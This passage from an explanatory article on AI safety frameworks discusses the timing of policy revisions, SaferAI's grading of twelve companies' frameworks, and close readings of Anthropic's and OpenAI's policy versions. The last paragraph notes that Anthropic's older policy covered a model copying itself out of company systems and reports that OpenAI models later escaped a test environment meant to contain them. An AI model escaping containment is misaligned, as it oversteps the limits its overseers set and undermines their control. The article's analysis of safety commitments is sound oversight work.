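| Long before the rules bind | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Just before the rules bind | 54 | 56 | 49% |

With these numbers, a late revision is about as likely to be justified as not. An outsider has good reason to trust it less than an early one, but not to assume bad faith. A ban on late revisions would protect 56 sound rules and leave 54 outdated ones in force.

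A developer could reduce the conflict by applying the old rule to its upcoming model and the new rule to the next one. Anthropic could have launched Claude Opus 4 under the original footnote and used the new one for its successor. If it could not meet the original footnote, it could have admitted that and explained why it considered the launch safe anyway. Delaying the change would not work for a rule that makes people less safe, such as a test that exposes staff to a dangerous pathogen, but few of the rules that developers have relaxed do that.

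### What outside graders have measured

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published grades for twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from things that none of them was doing.

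This method compares companies at one moment, which makes it less useful for judging revisions. It also grades what a company has written, so a company could raise its score with a well-specified promise that it doesn't keep.

In October 2024, SaferAI compared version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy with an earlier version and lowered the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, largely because the new policy was less specific. But Anthropic had removed details on purpose, after finding that they went out of date. The lower rating shows that outsiders had less to hold the company to, which is a loss, but it does not show that the old details were worth keeping. No published grading seems to apply the same criteria to every version since 2023.

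Individual readers have compared versions passage by passage. This depends heavily on one person's judgment, but it lets the reader judge separately whether a framework has improved and whether it is good enough, which a single score combines. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate," especially for misaligned models.

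Close reading can also reveal changes that a company has not announced. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the 2023 and 2024 policies, points out that the old policy was about "containment," which was meant to cover both theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new policy covered only security against theft. The old policy required little protection against self-copying at ASL-3, so the immediate loss was small. But Anthropic did not mention the change in its changelog, and 21 months later OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to contain them.
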